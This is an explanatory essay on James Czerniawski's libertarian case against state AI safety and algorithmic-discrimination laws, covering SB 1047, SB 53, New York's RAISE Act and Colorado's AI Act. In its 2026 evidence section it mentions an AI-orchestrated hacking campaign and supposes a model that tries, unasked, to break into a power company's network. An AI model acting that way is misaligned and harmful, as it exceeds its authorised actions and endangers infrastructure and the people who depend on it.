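# James Czerniawski's libertarian case against state AI safety bills

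## Who James Czerniawski is and how he thinks AI should be governed

James Czerniawski is an American technology policy analyst who argues that states should not write their own rules for artificial intelligence (AI). He thinks existing law already covers most of the harm AI can do, and that Congress should set one national standard that leaves companies largely free to build and sell the technology. He has made this argument since 2024, while state legislatures considered hundreds of AI bills and Congress struggled to agree on a framework. He has made it mostly in short pieces, including testimony, a regulatory comment, a newsletter and quotations in press releases, and he often leaves out steps in his reasoning.

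### Career and employers

Czerniawski earned a bachelor's degree in economics and early American history at the State University of New York at Purchase and a master's in economics at George Mason University. According to his Consumer Choice Center staff biography, *James Czerniawski*, he was a fellow of the Mercatus Center, a research institute that favours free markets, while at George Mason. By 2021 he was the technology analyst at the Libertas Institute in Utah, described as a "free-market think tank" on his Foundation for Economic Education author page, *James Czerniawski*.

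He then became senior policy analyst for technology and innovation at Americans for Prosperity, a national group that campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation. The group has 35 state chapters, according to FreedomFest's *James Czerniawski*, a 2024 conference biography. The Washington Post's *What a GOP Sweep of Congress Would Mean for Tech Policy* (2024) described him as an analyst at the "Koch-backed" group, referring to the donor network of the industrialist Charles Koch.

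On 1 July 2025 he moved to the Consumer Choice Center in Washington as head of emerging technology policy, a role that includes AI, data privacy, antitrust and video games (Consumer Choice Center, 2025). The Center calls itself an independent, nonpartisan consumer advocacy group. In announcing his hiring, it invited readers to enquire about sponsorship but named no sponsors, so the announcement doesn't show whether technology companies fund the work.

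Government surveillance is his other main subject. He testified twice to the House Judiciary Committee within a year. In *CCC Encourages Congress to End Warrantless Surveillance Under FISA Section 702*, Czerniawski (2026) asked the Senate to require agencies to get a warrant before searching foreign-intelligence databases for Americans' messages. His work on AI shows the same distrust of state power.

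Czerniawski does not call himself a libertarian in his main documents on AI, and the word does not appear in his biographies either. His own phrase is "light touch". The phrase "free-market principles" appears in the blurb for American Potential's *Protecting Innovation* (2025), a podcast episode with him. "Libertarian" therefore describes the content of his views rather than a label he uses. It fits most of them, but it fits less well with his wish for a federal law that would override the states, or his admiration for a large federal vaccine programme.

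### The main documents

The earliest is Americans for Prosperity (2024), a newsletter to supporters that Czerniawski signed for the group's sister foundation. It criticizes President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. He objected that the order stretched the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on emergency production, to regulate an industry in peacetime, and he warned against "the doomer vision of the technology". "Doomer" is a dismissive label for people who think advanced AI may cause catastrophe or human extinction. Some of the newsletter's sharpest language comes from allies he quotes.

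His fullest statement is Americans for Prosperity (2025), a comment he wrote with Faith Burns, the group's energy policy fellow. It is dated 14 March 2025 and addressed to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting ideas for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. At least a third of it concerns electricity for data centres. Twelve days later Czerniawski (2025) testified under his own name to a Texas House committee, asking it not to advance the state's AI governance bill, HB 149, as then written.

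The Consumer Choice Center's statements give less detail about Czerniawski's views. On 12 December 2025, the day after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws (Roth Jackson, *The Federal AI Preemption Push*, 2025), the Center issued *American AI Leadership Requires a National Framework*. That statement and the Center's *Consumers Win With White House’s National AI Policy Framework* (2026) each quote Czerniawski for a few sentences, and the rest of the text is the Center's. His colleague Yaël Ossowski made the Center's argument for a temporary ban on state AI laws in *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, although Czerniawski and Burns had already asked for a moratorium of their own in March 2025. Czerniawski did sign the Center's *Data Centers Aren’t the Villain in America’s Energy Story*, where he argues that governments should speed up permits for power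 plants and transmission lines instead of curbing demand. That article applies his general view to energy and does not discuss AI rules.

### Existing law first, then harmful uses

Czerniawski starts with existing law. In the Americans for Prosperity comment, he and Burns write that "in many instances, existing laws can and do apply to AI," but they give no example. In Texas, he borrowed examples from Glenn Youngkin, the governor of Virginia, who had just vetoed a bill similar to the first Texas draft. Youngkin's list of matters that current law covers included discrimination, privacy, data use and libel.

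If a company publishes an AI-written article that falsely accuses a shopkeeper of fraud, the shopkeeper can sue for libel much as if an employee had written it, without a new AI statute. The argument is strong here because both the publisher and the falsehood are known. It is weaker where the injured person never learns that a system made the decision, or where a court must decide whether the developer, the business that deployed the system or the user is at fault. The words "in many instances" allow for such gaps, but Czerniawski does not explain in the comment or the testimony how a legislature should find them.

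Where new rules are necessary, he wants them to govern what people do with AI, not the technology itself. The comment recommends rules that are "use-case oriented" and "harm focused", and credits the idea to a 2024 filing by Neil Chilson and Logan Whitehair of the Abundance Institute, an allied think tank. In the case of sexual deepfakes, a rule on uses would punish whoever makes and spreads the fake image, while a rule on the technology would put duties on whoever built the image generator, including developers who publish open-source AI for strangers to run and modify. ALEC Action, the advocacy arm of a network of conservative state legislators, used sexual deepfakes as its example when it opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on safety duties for developers of the most capable models. It wanted rules to "address concrete harms" and to reach the people who break the law.

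### Acting after harm, and the case against precaution

The same sentence of the comment calls for "ex post enforcement". Ex post rules impose penalties or liability after harm occurs. Ex ante rules impose duties beforehand, such as testing a product, obtaining a permit or staying out of a line of business. The European Union's AI Act has ex ante rules. Its first prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025 and, as Foley & Lardner's *The AI Republic* points out, apply whether or not harm has occurred. One of them covers social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and then treats them worse in unrelated settings. Under an ex post regime, a company could sell such a score and would face penalties or liability only if somebody showed that it had led to harm, such as an unlawful refusal of housing.

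The computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) expressed the intuition behind this approach in his title, *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*. The intuition has some appeal, but governments do restrict certain capabilities before anyone misuses them, and few people think a neighbour should be free to store explosives until they cause harm. Enforcement after the fact also requires that the victim can identify a defendant who is able to pay, and that money can repair the damage. It suits a wrongful bank charge much better than an irreversible disaster, which is why this point was so central to the dispute over SB 1047.

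Czerniawski does favour rules set in advance for the government's use of technology. A warrant is one such rule, since an agency must obtain it before it searches. In his letter to the Senate, he wrote that "strict guardrails" must bind the government's use of technology. He cited wrongful arrests that followed from biased facial recognition. He resists advance rules for private developers, presumably because the state can jail people and they can't switch to another provider as a company's customers can. His position is coherent, but it rests on a judgement that companies are less dangerous than the state, which the people most worried about very powerful AI systems do not share.

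Along with preferring to wait, Czerniawski rejects the precautionary principle. Its best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection. Czerniawski and Burns define the principle more critically, as a bias that "fixates on worst case outcomes" and discounts the potential benefits of experiments by industry.

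Their example is nuclear power. They write that the United States has licensed and completed only one new reactor in the nearly fifty years since it set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and they blame permitting barriers and regulation. (Burns is the energy specialist, so the example may be hers.) The count is too low by at least one, because two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which the commission licensed in 2012, entered service in 2023 and 2024. The industry did nearly stop building, but licensing was only part of the reason. Construction also ran far over budget, and natural gas was cheap for years. The example does support the claim that caution has downsides that are easy to miss, since nobody sees the power stations that were never built. It doesn't show how much would be lost under a particular AI rule.

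### Sandboxes and other remedies

Czerniawski's oldest proposal is the regulatory sandbox, which he was promoting years before he wrote about AI bills. In a short text for Libertas, he presented it as an alternative to fitting "a square peg in a round hole", meaning forcing new kinds of business into old legal categories. The Pioneer Institute's *A Better Way to Regulate* describes an example of the problem. The entrepreneur Alex Carter put about $250,000 into a service that let drivers share the cost of car repairs. Utah's regulators shut it down because it looked too much like insurance. Nobody had been harmed, but Carter could not afford lawyers and closed the company.

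A sandbox would have worked roughly as follows. Carter applies to the state and names the insurance rules that block his service. The regulator temporarily waives them, and he sells the service to real customers under supervision, reporting results along the way. Officials then have evidence on whether the rules protected anyone, and can recommend that legislators keep, change or repeal them. In Utah's scheme, which covers every industry, waivers last up to two years, according to the Libertas Institute's *Biggest Win for Freedom Award Given to Libertas*. Rees Empey (2025), also of Libertas, described the same steps to a Kansas Senate committee, with trials of two years or more.

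The regulatory sandbox began in British financial technology, according to IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Inspires Similar Regulatory Initiatives in Canada and other States*. Arizona brought it to the United States in 2018. Utah passed its sandbox law for all industries in 2021, and Czerniawski explained it on ALEC's podcast *Regulatory Sandbox w/ James Czerniawksi of Libertas and Jonathon Hauenschild* (2021). In the 2025 comment, he and Burns cite the sandbox of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, as a model for AI. They date it to 2016 and credit the first Trump administration, but that administration took office in 2017. According to *The Sandbox Paradox*, a law review article, the bureau finalised the scheme in 2019.

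Utah has since applied the idea to AI. Its AI Policy Act of March 2024, the subject of the Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox*, set up a "learning laboratory". A state office studies AI products with the companies that make them and can grant temporary relief from state rules. Czerniawski recommended the laboratory to Texas as "a more compelling path forward". But the Act also regulates AI by requiring some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with it.

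This remedy is in some tension with his first principle. If existing law protects people from AI, a programme that suspends existing law removes protection. Waiving only the licensing rules that decide who may enter a trade, while keeping general law such as fraud and libel in force, would reconcile the two, but the comment does not make this distinction.

Other critics come from his own side of politics. A company inside a sandbox escapes costs that its competitors outside still bear, which *The Sandbox Paradox* calls "regulatory privilege" in its subtitle. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) faulted that year's federal AI sandbox bill for granting broad and lengthy waivers "without a clear rationale", concentrating authority in the White House, and having no way to turn the lessons into wider reform. The last fault seems the most serious, because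 without a way to apply its lessons more widely, a sandbox only grants exemptions.

A federal version had been the "ultimate goal" at Libertas, according to the State Policy Network, an association of free-market think tanks. Czerniawski and Burns endorse one, Utah Senator Mike Lee's PIONEER Act, which would create an Office of Federal Regulatory Relief inside the White House office that reviews agencies' regulations. Companies could apply there for waivers of federal rules. The comment cites the bill's text from the 118th Congress, which had ended two months earlier, so Lee would have had to reintroduce it.

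Right-to-compute laws leave existing rules in place and make new ones harder to write. Under Montana's version, which the governor signed in April 2025, a government that restricts the lawful private use of computing must show that the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. This moves the burden of proof from the developer to the state, which nearly reverses the precautionary principle. When Czerniawski testified in March, he still described the Montana and New Hampshire measures as proposals, and he liked them because they force "a narrowly tailored approach to regulation". Montana's Act does place one duty on businesses, requiring operators who let AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy.

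His most ambitious proposal is modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme of 2020 that helped to produce several COVID-19 vaccines in about nine months. Czerniawski and Burns want a counterpart for AI in health care, and then one in every agency. They treat the programme as proof of what companies can do once government removes obstacles. But the government also spent heavily on doses before anyone knew whether they worked, and manufacturers still ran trials on tens of thousands of volunteers before the Food and Drug Administration authorised any vaccine. A faithful copy for medical AI would keep testing before release and use public money to speed it up.

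## His objections to SB 1047 and to rules on building powerful models

SB 1047 is the best-known American attempt to impose the kind of advance duties that Czerniawski opposes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it to regulate developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The legislature passed it with votes from both parties in late August 2024, which Kohler and Klaus (2024) called a feat that Congress had not managed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

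### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered one (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation. A firm that spent $20 million training a model from scratch would therefore have had no duties under the bill, even if the agency had lowered the computing thresholds.

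The duties concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

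Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to promptly shut down every copy it controlled. It also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for danger and when it would order a shutdown, publish a redacted version, and give the state attorney general the full one on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and from 2026 an independent auditor would check their compliance every year.

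"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, which a company meets by doing what a careful company in its position would have done. The stricter June 2024 draft required "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk, according to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The attorney general could sue over violations. Developers who broke the safety rules could face civil penalties only if the violation had caused death, injury, or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations 30%. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that meant up to $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, and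 could seek a court order even before any harm had occurred.

### The charge of "massive bureaucracy"

Czerniawski's recorded criticism of SB 1047 is brief. In two sentences of the March 2025 Americans for Prosperity comment, he and Burns called the bill "extraordinarily bad", wrote that it sought to "create a massive bureaucracy to oversee the sector and regulate it", and praised Newsom for recognising a "deeply flawed approach". In August 2024, the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, led a coalition letter against the bill, which neither Czerniawski nor Americans for Prosperity signed.

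The bureaucracy charge fits the June draft better than the bill that Newsom vetoed. The draft would have set up a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certifications, accredit auditors, advise the attorney general on violations and charge fees to cover its costs. Legislators removed the division before the final vote but kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency, with one seat for the AI industry and another for the open-source community. Developers would not have needed a licence, but the agency would have updated the computing thresholds, written binding audit rules and issued guidance, all subject to the board's approval.

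A nine-member board is not a massive bureaucracy, though it might have grown, and the bill left important details for the agency and the board to settle later. But most of the work would have fallen on private companies. Developers would have paid for auditors and compliance staff, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The cost to these companies is a stronger objection to the bill than the size of the board.

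Supporters usually replied to complaints about cost that few companies would bear it. Wiener stressed that the bill applied only above the $100 million and $10 million thresholds, which would exempt most smaller startups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, was one of the bill's three sponsors. In *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point*, its vice president of political affairs, Gandhi (2024), rejected the idea that the dispute was between innovation and regulation and described the bill as a measure for the most powerful models.

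That reply works well against Czerniawski's most developed point about cost. In the Washington Examiner's *An important new AI battle is just beginning* (2025), a column about state AI laws in general, he argued that large companies have the lawyers to handle regulation that would trip up "an upstart AI firm". But an upstart without the money for lawyers couldn't afford a $100 million training run. The thresholds don't protect upstarts from indirect effects, though, because many small companies build on models that larger ones release, and they would lose out if the bill made those developers more reluctant to release them.

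### What Newsom objected to

The veto partly supports Czerniawski. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is close to Czerniawski's view that rules should govern uses. But Newsom did not complain about bureaucracy, and he mentioned the board only when summarising the bill.

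Other parts of Newsom's veto message contradict Czerniawski's position. Newsom worried that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, which is a reason to regulate more developers. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", called for "proactive guardrails", and thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Czerniawski and Burns mentioned none of this when they praised the veto.

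Some supporters of the bill thought Newsom had misdescribed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, wrote that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. His description is closer to the bill's text than "massive bureaucracy" is, but it understates the bill, which went beyond disclosure by banning the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

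### "Science fiction" and the argument from risk

Czerniawski stated his view of catastrophic risk mainly in the 2024 Americans for Prosperity newsletter, which does not mention SB 1047. He warned against the "doomer vision" and urged the country not to let "fear stymie progress". He also quoted Brian Chau, who led the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, on "well-funded extremists" and billionaires "kept up at night by science fiction". The passage comes from The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), where Chau was largely concerned with political control of what AI systems produce. That is a serious subject, but it has little to do with whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

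The argument for SB 1047 went roughly as follows. Future models may be able to cause, or help people cause, mass casualties. Developers can't yet reliably tell before release which models are dangerous. Some of the harm would be irreversible, and a developer that releases a model early collects the profit while other people bear most of the risk. To rebut this argument, a critic would have to deny at least one of these claims. Chau's passage describes who makes the argument and who funds them, but the argument could be sound even if that description were accurate. The description is also incomplete. The Assembly committee opened its analysis with a June 2024 letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of risks up to human extinction.

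"Science fiction" can be read more charitably as a claim that the risk is very unlikely. That was a respectable position in 2024, when the same committee described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Czerniawski and Burns also made the better argument in their comment that policymakers should understand a technology before they write rules for it. But Czerniawski isn't consistently sceptical of worst cases. In the Washington Examiner column, he warned that a world built on Chinese AI "will devastate the U.S. and the globe economically".

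### When the developer cannot pay

A low probability of harm isn't enough reason to reject safety rules if the possible harm is large enough, and enforcement after the fact is weakest for large harms. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed what he called the judgment-proof problem. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent harms that exceed its assets.

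Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected cost to society is $50 million, but a developer with $2 billion in assets can lose only those assets, so its own expected cost is $2 million. If a $10 million precaution would remove the risk entirely, society would gain a net $40 million, but the developer would refuse to spend $10 million to save $2 million. More generally, a company that considers only its own liability will reject any precaution that costs more than the probability of harm multiplied by its assets.

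With these numbers, the problem disappears once a company has more than $10 billion to lose. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each earn more than that in a year, and by late 2025 investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars. The example therefore applies much better to small or thinly funded developers than to today's largest laboratories, which makes Czerniawski's preference for liability easier to defend for harms of this size.

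The problem returns when the harm is larger. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion pandemic has an expected cost of $10 billion. A company worth $500 billion would count only $500 million of that, so it would turn down a $1 billion precaution worth ten times its price. The disaster may also wipe out the company's value, leaving victims little to collect. Compulsory insurance would help, but it is also a duty imposed in advance, and insurers might not cover losses on that scale.

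Shavell also argued, in a 1984 article, that liability has an advantage over regulation where companies know more about the risks than officials do. That is probably true of frontier AI, which is a point in Czerniawski's favour. SB 1047 partly addressed this gap in knowledge by letting developers write their own protocols. The bill also let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying. Czerniawski and Burns did not discuss defendants who can't pay.

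### Open-source AI

Czerniawski and Burns also defended open-source AI. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, lets other people run and modify it without asking the developer. They argued that this spreads the technology, helps entrepreneurs learn and build faster, and keeps the United States competitive. They wanted the law to be "agnostic" about whether a tool is open or closed.

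As evidence of the economic benefits, they cited an estimate that open source has created more than $8 trillion in value. It comes from a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, who studied widely used open-source software such as the code that runs websites. The paper estimates that writing the code once would cost about $4 billion, and that it would cost $8.8 trillion if every company that used it had to recreate it. The larger figure shows how valuable it is to share something that is cheap to copy, and the same is probably true of AI models. But the study did not estimate the value of AI models, and replacement cost does not account for harm from misuse.

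The comment also predicted a challenge under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the ban targeted what the code did. Model weights seem harder to defend as speech than source code, since people do not read them to learn anything. A rule against publishing dangerous weights would face a serious challenge, but the outcome is uncertain.

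The main reply to Czerniawski is that nobody can recall released weights. If a company runs a model on its own servers and discovers that it helps people attack power grids, the company can block those users, add safeguards or switch the model off. Once strangers have downloaded the weights, they can keep using the old version and strip out its safeguards. Enforcement after the fact is weak here because the person who misuses the model may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. A rule that treats open and closed models alike ignores this difference. But outside researchers can examine open models for flaws, and an American rule does not stop foreign developers from publishing theirs.

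SB 1047 did not ban open release. The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, and the Assembly committee assured open-source users that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Developers did have to take reasonable care over some copies that other people had altered, but the bill defined these copies poorly. Read literally, the definition included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, although removing safeguards usually costs far less. Developers considering open release therefore had good reason to worry about what they would be held responsible for, and Czerniawski's concern about the bill seems best founded on this point.

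### The laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and its work informed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, the law requires developers of frontier models to publish reports on their safety testing and to notify the state of critical incidents. Those with at least $500 million in revenue must also publish detailed safety frameworks. The law targets catastrophic risks, which MultiState summarises as incidents that injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

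SB 53 dropped most of what Czerniawski could have objected to in SB 1047, including the oversight board, the annual audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Advocates of stricter rules think it dropped too much. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply by publishing a statement that it does almost nothing about the risks its models pose, and could abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy.

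New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the March 2026 amendment brought it close to California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

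Czerniawski criticised both states during this period without naming either law. In a March 2026 statement through the Consumer Choice Center, he predicted that new consumer AI products "will be brought to a halt" if a few states adopted "over-the-top regulations". SB 53 had been in force since January, and developers kept releasing models. Either his prediction was wrong or he didn't mean laws like SB 53, and his statement doesn't make clear which.

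It is also unclear whether he would accept a law that mainly requires disclosure. In October 2024 his employer's sister foundation submitted a comment opposing a proposed federal rule that would have required developers to report on advanced models, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AI regulation* page. But the foundation objected in its announcement to the use of emergency powers, and the comment was the foundation's rather than his.

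### Evidence from 2026

The evidence of dangerous AI capabilities has become much stronger since Czerniawski's newsletter, especially in cybersecurity. Anthropic says that in late 2025 it disrupted the first reported espionage campaign in which AI orchestrated the hacking. In 2026, its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. SB 1047 listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among its critical harms, and it is now hard to dismiss a model that could help with such an attack as science fiction.

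Researchers can also discover dangerous behaviour before it harms anyone. Suppose a model under test tries, without being asked, to break into a power company's network, and a researcher stops it in time. A legal system that acts only after harm would have nothing to penalise. SB 1047 treated autonomous behaviour that a user had not requested as a reportable safety incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so the developer might well have had to report the attempt to the attorney general.

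Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concluded in June 2026 that transparency laws are not enough. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wants rigorous testing and audits of frontier models, as with cars, aircraft and drugs, and a government power to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. His proposal goes further than SB 53 and, in some respects, SB 1047. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that the Trump administration, which was openly dismissive of AI safety in early 2025, also began to reconsider after a new frontier model appeared.

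Companies that ask for regulation may have selfish reasons. Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that some wanted to crush future competitors, and Czerniawski has made the related point that complicated rules favour large firms. That is a good reason to examine Anthropic's proposals closely, but it doesn't affect whether the vulnerabilities are real, which software maintainers can check for themselves. Maintainers can also use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers do, the kind of benefit Czerniawski fears rules made in advance would delay.

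## His objections to algorithmic discrimination laws in Colorado and Texas

Legislators in Colorado and Texas were trying to prevent more ordinary harms than SB 1047 was, such as a computer program unfairly denying someone a job, a loan or a flat. Their bills also came closer to the kind of rule Czerniawski says he wants, because they applied to particular uses of AI rather than to the building of powerful models. He opposed them anyway, arguing mostly that compliance would cost too much and that existing law already covered most of the harm.

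### How the Colorado AI Act was meant to work

Suppose a Denver retailer with 400 employees buys a program that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and its recruiters interview only those who score above 70. The Colorado AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, would have covered this program. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classified a system as "high-risk" if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in one. These were decisions that significantly affected a person's access to work, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services, or the price or terms of any of these. A system was a substantial factor if its output assisted the decision and could change the result. The scoring program meets that test even though a recruiter makes the final choice, because a low score rules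 out an interview.

The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential "treatment or impact", which covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, as the retailer would if it set the program to mark down anyone over 50. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule falls more heavily on one group without enough justification. Suppose the program deducts points for gaps in employment, and 200 men and 200 women apply. If 80 men and 48 women score above 70, the pass rates are 40% and 24%, so women pass at 60% of the men's rate. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% was a warning sign. Under federal employment law, the retailer could still defend the deduction by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business. It would lose if an applicant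 showed that it had refused to adopt an equally good method with less effect on women.

Both companies had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. The developer also had to tell the retailer what kinds of data it had trained the program on, how it had tested for discrimination, and what the program's limits were. If the developer learned that the program had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the state attorney general and its known customers.

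The retailer, as the "deployer", had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to describe the program's purpose, data, performance and risks of discrimination, and what the retailer had done about those risks. The retailer also had to tell applicants about the program before using it on them. It had to give rejected applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible.

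In return, a company that met these requirements gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, so the state would have to produce evidence to the contrary if the attorney general sued. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, but applicants kept any claims they had under other laws. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk programme and the impact assessment if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. They still had to give applicants the notices and the appeal.

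### Whether anti-bias bills misunderstand the technology

In the 2024 Americans for Prosperity newsletter, Czerniawski complained of "anti-bias proposals that misunderstand how the technology works", but he named no bill and gave no argument.

A good argument of this kind is that a law demanding equality on every measure would be impossible to obey. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of the women and 20 of the men are qualified. A program recommends 50 women, 40 of them qualified, and 20 men, 16 of them qualified. In each group, it finds 80% of the qualified people, and 80% of its recommendations are correct. But it wrongly recommends 10 of the 50 unqualified women (20%) and only 4 of the 80 unqualified men (5%). The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2016 that an imperfect tool can't equalise all three rates when the groups differ in the share who are qualified.

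Colorado's act required reasonable care to avoid discrimination, although the James Madison Institute, an allied think tank, wrote that the state had attempted to require audits ensuring that AI systems "would never discriminate". A retailer that tested its hiring program, found the problem with deducting points for employment gaps and stopped doing so could have complied even if some difference in pass rates remained.

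The complaint about vague wording is better founded. In August 2025, Czerniawski and 19 other signatories sent Colorado's leaders a letter, TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado's AI Law (SB 24-205)*. They warned that the act could cover "everyday, low-risk tools" and noted that the state's own task force wanted clearer definitions of "consequential decision" and "substantial factor". The act excluded spreadsheets and calculators only if they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A recruiter who asked a chatbot to summarise a CV might unknowingly have brought the employer under the act.

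### Whether existing law is enough

The signatories also wrote that "in most cases, current law already protects consumers". This is largely true on paper for the hiring program. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits both disparate treatment and disparate impact in employment, whether a manager or a program does the screening.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case Czerniawski does not cite in his main statements, supports him here because a federal judge in California let it proceed without needing a new AI statute. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and been rejected every time. In July 2024 the judge let him sue Workday itself, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim.

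Civil rights and consumer groups reply that most people in Mobley's position never find out what happened to them. Mobley had an unusual clue, since one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. A woman rejected by the retailer's program would normally get only a polite email. To prove disparate impact, she would need the pass rates for men and women, which the retailer and the developer hold.

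The industry made much the same point, but to argue against the right of appeal. The Colorado Technology Association objected that consumers won't know whether discrimination caused a decision, and so could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse" (The Colorado Sun, 2024). If consumers can't tell whether discrimination caused a decision, they also can't easily use existing law to challenge it.

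In *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, the Public Interest Coalition, which included the ACLU of Colorado, the state AFL-CIO and Consumer Reports, listed direct notice and impact assessments among the things it liked about the act. EFF, a digital civil liberties group, argued that assessments make companies look for problems instead of "doing nothing" until a victim comes forward. It also feared that the presumption of reasonable care would make it harder for individuals to prove discrimination. That fear seems misplaced, since the presumption applied only in suits by the attorney general.

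The case for notice seems convincing, because a short notice costs companies little and existing law is hard to use without it. The case for impact assessments is weaker. Companies would have assessed themselves, and the attorney general would have seen the results only on request. New York City has required independent bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers there and found published audits from only 18. Employers can decide for themselves whether the city's law covers their tools, so the figure doesn't show how many broke the law. But it suggests that a testing requirement can produce little information unless somebody enforces it.

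Existing law has also weakened in practice since Czerniawski began making this argument. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Private suits like Mobley's remain possible, but they depend even more on victims discovering what happened.

### What Polis wrote when he signed

In Americans for Prosperity's *AI Action Plan* (2025), Czerniawski and Burns wrote that even Colorado's governor, Polis, saw that the state's law could create "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI". They also wrote that Colorado was starting a race toward a patchwork of state laws that would "tamper innovation and deter competition".

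The first quotation is accurate and, if anything, they softened it. Polis wrote that the law "creates" such a regime, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. The second quotation, including the odd verb "tamper", also comes from his letter, but he was describing what a patchwork of state rules "can" do, not predicting this law's effects.

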